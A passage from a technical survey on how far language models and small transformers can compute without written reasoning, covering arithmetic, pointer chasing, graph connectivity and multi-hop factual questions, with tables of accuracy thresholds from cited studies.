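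This is the reverse of what the small networks learned first, but those networks output the lowest digit first. Both kinds of model do badly on the middle digits, which the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) also identifies as a particular weakness of language models.

In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), Deng said that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication and the newer o1 with numbers of more than nine digits. As a reasoning model, o1 works through a problem before it answers, so the nine-digit figure is for multiplication with chain-of-thought. The four-digit figure shows where GPT-4o struggles without chain-of-thought only if the model didn't write out its working.

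At least one newer model has a 50% threshold above four digits with reasoning switched off. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on tasks that included multiplying four-digit numbers. They disabled reasoning and started each model's response with "Answer:". Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on the multiplication problems with ten solved examples in the prompt.

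Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, presented 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. They summarise the difficulty of a problem by its load,

C = (total digits in both factors) × (non-zero digits in both factors).

If both factors have n digits and contain no zeros, C is 4n², so three digits give 36, four give 64 and five give 100. A logistic curve of accuracy against C was fitted for each model. The table shows the curves for ordinary numerals in terms of the number of digits instead of C.

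| Model | Load at 50% accuracy | Digits per factor at 50% | Fitted accuracy at 3, 4 and 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 3.6 | 86%, 18%, under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 3.6 | 91%, 18%, under 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 3.7 | 90%, 21%, under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 4.1 | 99%, 68%, 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 4.2 | 98%, 67%, 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 4.3 | 97%, 72%, 8% |

All of these models fall short of Qwen3.5-397B's 90.6% at four digits, but their figures are weaker evidence about direct answers. Balter and colleagues were comparing input formats, and some models may have written out part of their working. If so, those models' direct-answer thresholds are lower than the table shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, made no mistakes up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to drop only at about 360, or ten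 digits per factor. The load is also a rough measure of difficulty. An 8-digit by 2-digit product has the same load as a 5-digit by 5-digit product, but takes 16 single-digit multiplications rather than 25.

The input format usually made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 50% load between 52.6 and 54.0 in all five formats. Grok 4.20 had the largest drop, from 69.9 for typed numerals to 50.8 for pictures of number words, or about 0.6 fewer digits per factor. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of the errors came from the calculation.

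Small errors compounding at a constant rate can't explain how steeply scores fall from three-digit to five-digit factors. Compounding is a common explanation for failures on long problems, and Gambardella and colleagues credit *Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) with a more formal proof of it. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25. If a model scored 90% at three digits and had the same chance of error on every product, it would score 0.9^(25/9), or 75%, at five. The fitted five-digit scores in the table are 8% or lower, so each part of the calculation must become less reliable as the numbers grow. Longer columns could cause this, and so could the scarcity of long products in training data.

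High scores on nine-digit multiplication are weak evidence about direct answering unless reasoning was off. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check from June 2026, asked models seven multiplications five times each, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. In the test by Balter and colleagues, GPT-5.4 has a fitted accuracy of only 1% at five digits, so these newer models may well have reasoned first or seen some of the products in training. Prior exposure is plausible because the list includes 1,234 × 5,678, and sequential digits are an obvious choice for anyone making up an example.

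### Addition errors in frontier models

Addition requires far less information from distant digits than multiplication does. When a model adds two numbers and writes the highest digit first, it has to determine for each digit whether a carry arrives from the column to the right. If the digits in that column add up to 10 or more, a carry arrives, and if they add up to 8 or less, it doesn't. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the next column to the right. This happens for 10% of random digit pairs, so one digit in ten needs a second column and one in a hundred needs a third.

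Models with little or no reasoning are much better at addition than at multiplication. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports excellent scores on addition for such models, but none exceeded 60% on multiplication, even with a measure that gives credit for near misses.

But models also fail at addition once the numbers are long enough. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models 100 additions at every length from 1 to 100 digits and told them to write only the answer. All six fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better. Several of the models, such as GPT-5, can reason before they answer, so these results don't cleanly measure accuracy without chain-of-thought.

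Two kinds of mistake account for most errors: 87.9% for Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% for GPT-5 and 92.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One is the close carry error, in which a model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. About 20% of columns present this risk. Bie and colleagues found that these errors occur largely independently of one another, so accuracy follows the constant-error curve q^m, where m is the number of close carries and q is the chance of getting each one right. With q = 95%, accuracy would fall to 50% at about 13.5 close carries, or numbers of about 68 digits. With q = 99%, it would fall to 50% at about 345 digits. This decline is gradual, unlike the sharp drop in multiplication.

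The other kind of error is misalignment, in which a model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. Tokenization explains part of this. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three, and it is more accurate when the number of digits is a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shift a number by three places. The Gemini models, which appear to read digits one at a time, most often shift it by one place.

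A close carry requires a model to distinguish 9 from 10, and misalignment means that it has paired up the wrong digits, so neither mistake suggests that the model has too few layers. Bie and colleagues note that transformers can in principle add exactly, but that current models seem to rely on unreliable methods.

### What a four-digit failure says about depth

A model's failure at a given input length does not necessarily show that it has too few layers for the task. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network with 10.6 million parameters that writes out its small products correctly but gets the sum wrong when it has to add as many as nine numbers at once. The paper concludes that adding nine terms in a single pass exceeds the depth of a six-layer transformer.

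The failure doesn't show that the network has too few layers. Bai's two-layer network forms the small products of a column, sums as many as four of them and includes the carry, all without written steps. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, does the same for columns of nine products. Attention can also do this kind of addition in parallel, and four-layer networks have learned to add 128 numbers modulo 60. To attribute the failure to depth, one would have to show that the same six-layer network still fails when it is trained with intermediate targets or writes the sum lowest digit first.

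A general-purpose model's failure at four digits is even weaker evidence of a depth limit. It shows that the model, as trained, can't reliably produce the answer within the passes it gets. Two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers when the lowest digit comes first, so a model with dozens of layers probably has enough depth for that version of the task. Complexity theory gives no reason to expect a depth limit here either, since multiplication is in TC0.

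The two-layer result doesn't cover the usual digit order, which is harder. A general-purpose model writes the leading digit first, and in cases like 3162 × 3163 it has to work out every carry before its first token. Applying Deng's method to a large open-weight model while keeping the usual order would test this case directly. If the threshold rose well above four digits, the original failure came from training, but if it stayed at four despite ample data, a limit on depth would become a serious explanation.

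## Following links: pointer chasing and graph reachability

In pointer chasing, a table links each item to another item, and the task is to start at one item and follow k links, or hops. In the table below, A links to D, D to G and G to E, so three hops from A lead to E.

Although each hop needs the result of the one before, a network can follow k links in fewer than k serial steps by working on all the items at once. In one such method, each item has its own position, which starts with a pointer to the item one link ahead. In each round, every position replaces its pointer with the one stored at the item it points to.

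| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link ahead (given) | D | F | I | G | B | H | E | C | A |
| 2 links ahead (after round 1) | G | H | A | E | F | C | B | I | D |
| 4 links ahead (after round 2) | B | I | G | F | C | A | H | D | E |
| 8 links ahead (after round 3) | I | E | H | A | G | B | D | F | C |

After round 1, A points to G and G points to B, so after round 2, A points to B. After r rounds, each position points to the item 2^r links ahead, so 8 hops take 3 rounds rather than 8. Hop counts that are not powers of 2 combine several pointers, as in 11 = 8 + 2 + 1.

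This doubling is the counterpart of multiplying permutations in pairs. It needs a position for every item, including items that the chain never visits.

### Layers needed for k hops

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies a version of the task that uses a string of letters instead of a table. Each hop finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter right after it. In the string baebcabebdea, the last letter is a. The previous a comes right before a b, so one hop gives b. The b before that one comes right before a c, so two hops give c.

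They prove that a decoder can follow k hops with

L = ⌊log2 k⌋ + 2 layers,

one attention head per layer and a width that doesn't grow with the string. The first layer tells each position which letter came before it, the second finds the links, and each further layer roughly doubles the distance covered. L layers can therefore handle up to 2^(L−1) − 1 hops, which is 7 for four layers and 127 for eight. A string of a million tokens can't hold a chain of more than a million hops, so 21 layers would be enough for any chain in it. The proof allows any calculation at all within a position, though, so a real layer may achieve less than a layer in the construction.

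The lower bound depends on a conjecture about networks of computers that each have little memory and exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture is that they need a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. Sanford and colleagues show that these computers can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. If the conjecture holds, then a transformer needs at least some constant times log k layers to follow k hops.

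That constant has no stated value, so the bound doesn't give a size threshold. It also covers only networks that are narrow compared with k, and chains that grow no faster than the square root of the string length. If constants are ignored, the bound would apply to a network with one head and a width of 4,096 only for chains of more than 4,096 hops, in strings of about 17 million tokens. The composition bound of Chen and colleagues doesn't depend on a conjecture, but it applies only to far longer prompts.

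Sanford and colleagues also trained networks of two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Each string came with a random number of hops between 0 and 16, and the network had to give the answer for every position. The table shows the networks of width 128.

| Layers | Parameters | Hops covered by the construction | Hops learned with small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 million | 1 | 1 |
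| 3 | 0.61 million | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.81 million | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.01 million | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 1.21 million | 31 | 16 (the most tested) |

The two-layer network had an error rate of at least 10% on everything beyond one hop. The three-layer network's error rate stayed below 1% for one and two hops, then rose rapidly. So the number of hops a network can learn does double with each layer.

The number of hops that the trained networks learned doubles with each added layer, as the formula in Sanford and colleagues' theorem predicts. They write that the match is exact, but the formula rounds log2 k down, and the results fit better if it is rounded up. For example, three layers should be enough for three hops, but the trained network learned only two. Networks with three to five layers reached a little over half the number of hops that the construction allows.

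The attention patterns also resemble the construction. In the six-layer network, a first-layer head attends to the previous token, a second-layer head follows one link, and deeper heads follow longer chains.

Some features of the experiment made the task easier to learn. Training included short chains as well as long ones, and every position had a target. With four letters and no letter twice in a row, a hop goes back only three positions on average, so 16 hops span only about 48 tokens. The networks' width of 128 also exceeded the string length, and the paper acknowledges that this may have let them memorize much of the string instead of following links. Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding a layer.

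### From chains to graphs

A vertex in a graph can have many links, and the connectivity problem is to decide whether any path joins two given vertices. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also solves this by doubling. It starts by marking every pair of vertices that share an edge. In each round, it marks a pair (i, j) if (i, v) and (v, j) are already marked for some vertex v. After r rounds, every pair joined by a path of at most 2^r edges is marked. In a graph with n vertices, the shortest path between two connected vertices has at most n − 1 edges, so ⌈log2 n⌉ rounds are enough.

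Each round takes two layers. One layer checks every triple (i, v, j), and the next checks whether any triple succeeded for the pair (i, j). Another 17 layers come first, mostly to work out which pair or triple each position represents, and a final layer reads off the answer. A graph with n vertices therefore needs

18 + 2·⌈log2 n⌉ layers.

Thirty-two layers allow seven rounds, enough for 128 vertices. The paper's simpler formula, n ≤ 2^((d−20)/2) for d layers, gives only 64 because it allows for worst-case rounding.

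The construction gets this low depth by using a separate position for every triple of vertices, so the input must include n³ blank padding tokens. For 128 vertices that is 2,097,152 tokens, on top of 16,384 for the table of edges. With 80 layers the limit is 2.1 billion vertices, which Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded, but a graph of that size would need about 10^28 padding tokens.

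The construction also needs attention heads that a decoder doesn't have. The positions for triples come after the positions for pairs, and the pairs have to read results from the triples in every round, so some heads must look ahead in the input while others look only backwards. A deployed language model is a decoder and usually receives a list of edges with no padding. The construction therefore doesn't show that a 32-layer language model can handle 128 vertices, or that it can't handle more.

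Sanford and colleagues give a construction that reads a list of edges without padding. Its depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's diameter instead of the number of vertices, but they don't specify the constants in its depth and width.

### Diameter instead of vertex count

The distance between two connected vertices is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. The diameter of a graph is the largest such distance. If one vertex links to 999 others, the graph has 1,000 vertices but a diameter of 2, so it needs one round of doubling. A chain of 11 vertices has a diameter of 10 and needs four rounds.

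Vertex count can be a poor measure of how much serial work a graph requires. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, ⌈log2 D⌉ rounds are enough for a graph of diameter D, so a graph with 128 vertices and a diameter of 8 would need only 24 layers instead of 32. The padding would stay the same.

To confirm that two vertices are connected, the network needs only enough range to cover the distance between them. If they are not connected, it also has to rule out longer paths, so its range must cover the diameter.

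Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, claim that a model with L layers can handle graphs with diameters up to 3^L but no larger. Each vertex has a position that stores a list of the vertices it can reach, at first only itself and its neighbours. Attention compares these lists. If each list covers vertices up to distance r, two lists overlap when their vertices are at most 2r apart, and copying the other vertex's list extends the reach to 3r. The reach therefore grows from 1 to 3, 9 and 27 over three layers.

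The proof is for a simplified transformer that has only attention layers, uses no softmax, and appends each layer's output to its stored values instead of adding it to them. The proof that 3^L is the maximum distance also assumes that no weight is negative. Ye and colleagues trained simplified networks without that restriction, which reached at least 99% accuracy only on pairs within the predicted distance of 9 for two layers and 27 for three. They tested the limit on standard transformers only with two layers, and it was again 9.

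So 3^L is a proved limit for the simplified model with non-negative weights, but not for transformers in general. Sanford and colleagues point out that a standard transformer whose width is at least the length of its input can collect the whole input at one position and compute the answer there with a feedforward network. The standard network in the connectivity study had a width of 512, and the full table of edges for the study's 20-vertex graphs has 400 entries. With large enough feedforward networks, two layers could in principle handle any diameter at that size. The limit of 9 therefore probably comes from how the network learned the task.

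The formula has little practical meaning for large models, because with 32 layers it gives a diameter of about 1.9 × 10^15, far larger than any prompt could contain.

### How oversized graphs teach a shortcut

A network can fail well below this limit if its training graphs are too large. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer network on random graphs of 20 vertices, with an 8% chance of an edge between each pair. It was almost perfect on new random graphs but got nearly every graph wrong when the vertices formed two separate chains of ten, even though the largest distance in these chains, 9, was within its range. It also failed on two separate groups of ten in which every vertex was linked to all the others in its group.

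To explain this, Ye and colleagues show that if the simplified model treats all vertices alike, its weights separate into two parts. One part combines information only along edges to extend paths. The other adds up information from the whole graph and predicts that two vertices are connected if both have many neighbours. This prediction is often right on random graphs, but every vertex in the two separate groups has nine neighbours, so the second part wrongly predicts connections between the groups.

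Suppose training includes a connected graph in which two vertices are 12 edges apart. The path-following part of a two-layer network can't reach that far, so it gives this pair a score of zero. The network can reduce its error only by strengthening the part that counts neighbours. Disconnected graphs weaken that part, because counting neighbours produces false connections in them. The mix of training graphs determines which part ends up stronger.

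Leaving out the graphs with a diameter above 9 let the same two-layer network generalize to the two chains and improved its results on the two groups. In experiments with the simplified model, a small share of oversized graphs did no harm, but the largest graphs within range were necessary. One-layer networks trained only on graphs with diameters up to 2 didn't learn to handle a diameter of 3.

So a measured threshold on graphs, like one on A5 lists, may partly reflect the sizes in the training data.

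### Long proofs without long chains

A problem may take many steps to write out even if few of them must be done in sequence. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, fine-tuned language models to judge whether logical statements are true. Some models learned to write a proof first, and others to answer directly. The researchers trained all the models on statements with shorter proofs and then tested them on statements with longer ones.

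Writing the proof generally helped on broad, shallow families of statements, which contained many different statements with fairly short proofs. Direct answers were more accurate on narrow families, including the one with the longest proofs. There the advantage was as much as 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters.

This does not show that the direct models carried out long chains of steps internally. In one of the narrow families, the question amounts to whether a given proposition occurs in a list, which a single lookup can answer. The other concerns pigeons that may each use only some of the available holes. Its proofs can be exponentially long, but deciding whether every pigeon can have its own hole is a matching problem with fast algorithms. The length of a proof is therefore a poor measure of serial depth. Separately, the models that wrote proofs often failed to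 finish on the deep families.

Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern in one-layer transformers that had to learn chains of symbols and predict whether one symbol leads to another. The longest chain a network could learn grew in proportion to its width when it answered directly, but only with the square root of the width when it listed the whole chain first. As the number of chains increased, direct answers generalized worse to longer distances, but answers given after listing the chain did not.

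Those chain lengths don't measure the number of hops at which a network fails either, because all the negative examples paired symbols from different chains. A network only had to recognise whether two symbols belonged to the same chain, which it could do without following any links.

### Paths without an easy shortcut

Star graphs make such shortcuts much harder. In these graphs, several branches of equal length lead out from a source, and the model has to output the first vertex on the branch that ends at a given target. All the branches look alike near the source, so the model has to trace the path between source and target.

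Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained each model on a single branch length, with only the final answer as feedback. An eight-layer network trained for this task learned branches of three edges but not four, and adding layers or heads didn't help. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five edges after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off. If a model works backwards from the target, it needs one fewer hop than the branch has edges, so these results correspond to 2, 4 and 6 hops.

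Even these figures are generous, because a model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches. Requiring 50% accuracy, corrected for guessing, could give lower figures.

The low numbers don't show that the models lack depth. Models that learned branches of five edges could also handle up to eight, so weights that can follow these longer paths exist. Training directly on six, seven or eight edges didn't find them, and the resulting models never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also distinguish between what a model can compute and what training finds. They cite Saparov and colleagues (2025), whose small transformers learned 15 or more steps from a mixture of short and long problems. The networks that learned to follow 16 hops in a string also had short chains to start from.

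When the models could write out the path from the target back to the source, 20 training updates were enough for branches of 20 edges.

### Looking up one fact per layer

Doubling works only when the links are in the prompt, where each item can have its own position. When a model has memorized the links as facts, most of the items don't appear in the question, so they have no positions to store their pointers.

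*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* tested this case with invented facts about 500 people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". It trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network from scratch on all the individual facts and some of the questions combining them. Each test question was a new combination of facts. The table shows how many training questions the network needed to reach 80% accuracy.

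| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | at most 20,000 | at most 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 | 12.5% to 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 1 to 2 million | 6% to 12.5% |

The ranges are wide because the study tested only certain amounts of data. It describes the growth as exponential, which fits these numbers, but three values of k are too few to establish the shape of the curve. As k increased, the network had to see a smaller share of the possible questions, so it was learning a rule and not just memorizing answers.

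More hops appear to require more training data mainly because there are more ways to combine relations. When the study allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, 20,000 training questions were again enough for four hops. This restriction made the number of possible questions the same as for two hops with all 20 relations. Training on easier questions first also reduced the amount of data needed considerably, but that amount still grew with k. Mixing easy and hard questions helped much less.

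In the four-hop network, the earlier intermediate people appeared in shallow layers and the later ones in deeper layers. This suggests that the network looks up one fact, passes the result to deeper layers and looks up the next. Consistent with this, the study found that the number of layers needed grows linearly with k.

Doubling would require the network to memorize combined facts, such as the teacher of each person's instructor. The study's data contain 8,000 individual facts but 120,000 two-hop combinations. Storing the combinations would save layers but require much more memory, and each further doubling would increase the memory needed again.

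The two methods predict very different thresholds for the same depth. The table assumes that a lookup takes only one layer, which is optimistic.

| Layers | Longest chain with doubling | Longest chain with one lookup per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 127 | 8 |
| 12 | 2,047 | 12 |
| 32 | about 2.1 billion | 32 |

Retraining a purpose-trained network with one more layer can show which method it uses. With doubling, the longest chain it can follow should become about twice as long, while with layer-by-layer lookup it should grow by at most one hop. This test works only if training finds a solution at both depths. Training didn't find one for the star graphs, and extra layers made no difference.

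## Multi-hop questions and arithmetic word problems

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon is the bridge entity, the unnamed person who connects the two facts. With chain-of-thought, a model can write "John Lennon" and then recall his spouse. Without it, the model has to identify Lennon and recall his spouse within one forward pass.

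A multi-hop question about facts the model learned from ordinary text is closer to how people use language models than a chain of links in a prompt. But researchers have much less control than in synthetic tasks. They rarely know which facts appeared together in the training data, and they can't count the serial steps a network needs to combine the facts in a question, even though they can count the facts.

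### The compositionality gap

A model may be able to recall both facts that a two-hop question requires and still fail to combine them. In 2022, Press and colleagues measured this failure as the compositionality gap, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose component facts it can recall. They found a substantial gap in several models.

In 2024, researchers began to look for the bridge entity inside the network. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether this indirect mention of Stevie Wonder triggered internal recall of him, and whether the model then used its stored information about his mother.

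Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced both lookups through the layers. They copied the network's internal values for one word at one layer into a second prompt, which made the model describe what they represented. If the description named John Lennon, the values represented him. The bridge usually appeared in the early layers, at the word "Imagine". The network then passed information to the last word of the prompt, where the final answer appeared in later layers. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, the bridge was readable from layer 9 on average and the answer from layer 13 or 14.

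### When the bridge appears too late

Suppose a 32-layer network stores the fact about Lennon's spouse only in layer 10. If the network identifies Lennon by layer 8, layer 10 can supply Yoko Ono. If it doesn't identify him until layer 12, 20 layers remain, but none of them stores the fact. Writing "John Lennon" as a token solves the problem, because the next pass starts with his name at the first layer.

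Biran and colleagues proposed this explanation after comparing questions that a model got right with ones it got wrong even though it could recall both facts. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge first became readable.

| Model | Layers | Bridge layer, right answers | Bridge layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 |
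| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

In four of the six models, the bridge appeared in later layers on average when the answer was wrong than when it was correct, but the difference reached three layers only in Llama 3 8B. These averages are weak evidence that the bridge's late appearance causes most failures.

A second experiment gives the explanation more support. Biran and colleagues took the internal values from a later layer, put them back into an earlier one and let the pass continue, so the layers in between processed them again. For up to 66% of the questions the model had answered wrongly, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so a fixed rule for choosing the layers would probably correct fewer questions.

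In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts about 693 people, their spouses and the spouses' birthplaces. Training included two-hop questions about 450 of these people, and the test asked about the other 243. All the models could recall the single facts and combine them in writing, but their direct answers were no better than chance. They argue that if the order of the layers were the only obstacle, models should still answer about half of all two-hop questions correctly, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order half the time.

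Balesni and colleagues then forced the facts into the right order by training Llama 3 8B on the marriages while updating only the lower layers, and on the birthplaces while updating only the layers above them. Direct accuracy stayed near chance, so correct order was clearly not enough. The training also made the model worse at recalling the individual facts, which weakens the result somewhat.

They suspect that the network represents the bridge in a form unsuited to the second step. Learning that Russ is married to Hay teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an output. Finding Hay's birthplace requires "Hay" as an input, and the internal values that work for one may not work for the other.

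Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found such a mismatch in an eight-layer network trained from scratch. The network learned all the single facts, but its two-hop training questions used only some of them. On new two-hop questions, it succeeded if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions, and always failed if it had learned that fact only on its own. In the failures, the lower layers still found the bridge by about layer 5. The lower layers can look up a single fact without the upper layers, so the upper layers had only learned to turn a finished answer into an output.

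Zhang and colleagues fixed this by giving the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four, so that the upper layers could look up anything the lower layers could. The network then succeeded on all types of two-hop question. It still had eight layers of computation, so the original failure did not come from too little depth. This also fits the late-bridge explanation, in which enough layers remain but can't supply the fact.

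*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou) divides the recall of a fact into four stages. It also traces many multi-hop failures to late in the process, in the final stage, when the network extracts the attribute specified by the relation.

### Accuracy at two to six hops

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately 15 open models, with reasoning off, directly answer questions that chain together one to six facts from the public database Wikidata. A two-hop example is "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They prepared 200 chains of each length and, for each model, kept only those in which it could recall every fact separately.

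They also excluded chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours, because a model might jump from one to the other, and chains in which the name of one entity gives away a later one.

For comparison, they put the facts in the prompt with invented names, so the models couldn't rely on memory. Each prompt also contained 16 other chains with the same relations, so choosing the end of one of the 17 chains at random would be right about 6% of the time. The table gives results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three families of open models.

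| Hops | Facts from memory, all three models | Facts in the prompt, Kimi |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | – | 99% |
| 4 | at most 12% | 81% |
| 5 | at most 12% | 58% |
| 6 | 2–6% | 29% |

The 50% threshold for facts recalled from memory is therefore below two hops for the weakest of these models and between two and four for the best. For facts given in the prompt, Kimi's threshold is between five and six hops. DeepSeek and Nemotron were both at least 94% accurate at three hops, but DeepSeek fell to chance by five and Nemotron by six.

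Accuracy from memory falls faster than it would at a constant error rate. The best model scores 64% at two hops. If it combined each additional fact with the same success rate, it would score 0.64³, or 26%, at four hops, but no model exceeded 12%.

A shortage of layers alone is unlikely to explain the low thresholds for facts in the prompt, since the doubling method for pointer chasing needs so few layers. General-purpose models may never have learned such a method, and they also need some layers to read a chain written in sentences.

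Accuracy at six hops was 36% to 71% when the prompt gave the facts with real names, compared with 4% to 29% when it gave the same facts with invented names. The models may have combined the prompt with facts learned in training. They could also have used the names to rule out unlikely answers, since a French director, for example, was probably born in France. Real names therefore make it harder to tell how many links a model followed.

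### Facts that occur together in training

Two entities can appear together in training text even if Wikidata doesn't link them. A biography of John Lennon may well mention both *Imagine* and Yoko Ono. A model trained on it could learn to associate the song with Ono and answer the two-hop question without using Lennon as a bridge.

Balesni and colleagues tested such shared documents with their invented facts. Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions directly when each marriage and the spouse's birthplace appeared in the same training document. It had failed when the facts came from separate documents. It also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts. The benefit of shared documents may come from a direct association between the first person and the city, so it doesn't prove that the model identified the spouse.

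A further experiment excluded this shortcut. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked about real properties of the things named in these facts, such as who created her favourite language. No training text could have linked the fictional person to the answer. Direct accuracy averaged about 20% over 63 types of question, well above chance. The model knew only about 65% of the real properties, so it combined the two facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it could have succeeded. Language models can therefore perform two lookups in one pass, but unreliably.

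It remains unclear why models can combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining, but not two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that models might internally represent facts from fine-tuning differently from facts learned in pretraining, but this wouldn't explain why models can combine one of each.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

Longer questions can be easier than their number of hops suggests. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. The table counts only questions whose component facts the model knew.

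| Hops | GPT-J 6B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% of 531 questions | 59% of 1,029 questions |
| 3 | 27% of 499 | 41% of 807 |
| 4 | 19% of 220 | 41% of 672 |

On MQuAKE, Llama 3 8B is as accurate at four hops as at three. It also scores far better at four hops than the much newer models in *ImplicitHop*, none of which exceeded 12%. A likely reason is that a model can guess the answers to many MQuAKE questions from part of the question. These counts don't include a guessing baseline, so they can't show how large this effect is.

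The order in which entities become readable inside the model supports this suspicion. Liu and colleagues applied Biran and colleagues' probing method to questions that the models answered correctly. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity was readable in Llama 3 8B from layer 4.6 on average, and the answer from layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer was readable at the end of the question from layer 4.2, but the first bridge entity was not readable until layer 5.6. A network that looked up each fact in turn would have to find the first bridge entity before the answer.

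Liu and colleagues think a model can guess likely answers from the last words of a question alone. If a question ends by asking for a country's official language, for example, the model could guess English before it has identified the country. They suggest this early guess influences the final answer. When they disturbed the shallow layers at the last few words, GPT-J became much less confident in its correct answers, especially on questions with more hops. The effect on Llama 3 8B was much weaker, so the stronger model probably relied less on such guesses.

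This doesn't rule out hop-by-hop lookup in general. The averages include only cases in which the probe could identify the entity, and readings from very shallow layers are noisy, although the four-hop result for Llama 3 8B held up after attempts to filter out the noise. In the network trained on invented facts about 500 people, which had fewer easy associations to use, earlier bridges did appear in shallower layers.

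### Arithmetic word problems

Word problems require a model to work out which calculations to do and then carry them out. For example, a baker sells 12 loaves at $3 each and 8 rolls at $1 each, then spends $20 on flour. How much money is left? The written solution has four steps: 12 × 3 = 36, 8 × 1 = 8, 36 + 8 = 44 and 44 − 20 = 24.

Kurtulush gave three models 800 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.1% with direct answers and 91.1% with chain-of-thought. Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.8% and 73.6%, and Qwen-2.5-32B scored 39.9% and 93.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, chain-of-thought raised the three scores by 55 to 68 percentage points. On two sets of multiple-choice questions that depend mainly on knowledge, it added at most 4.6 points.

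The results for Qwen-2.5-32B, grouped by number of steps, come closest to giving a size threshold. Kurtulush counted the calculator steps in each problem's worked solution.

| Steps in the solution | Problems | Direct answers | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Direct accuracy falls below 50% between two and six steps. The groups are too wide to locate the crossing point more exactly, since accuracy might already be below 50% at three steps if it is high enough at two. The last group is also small, and its one correct answer out of 14 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 31%.

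Accuracy with chain-of-thought stays above 90% in every group, so the model can understand the longer problems and do the arithmetic. But longer problems may also contain larger numbers or more information to keep apart, so the number of steps may not be the only reason accuracy falls without chain-of-thought.

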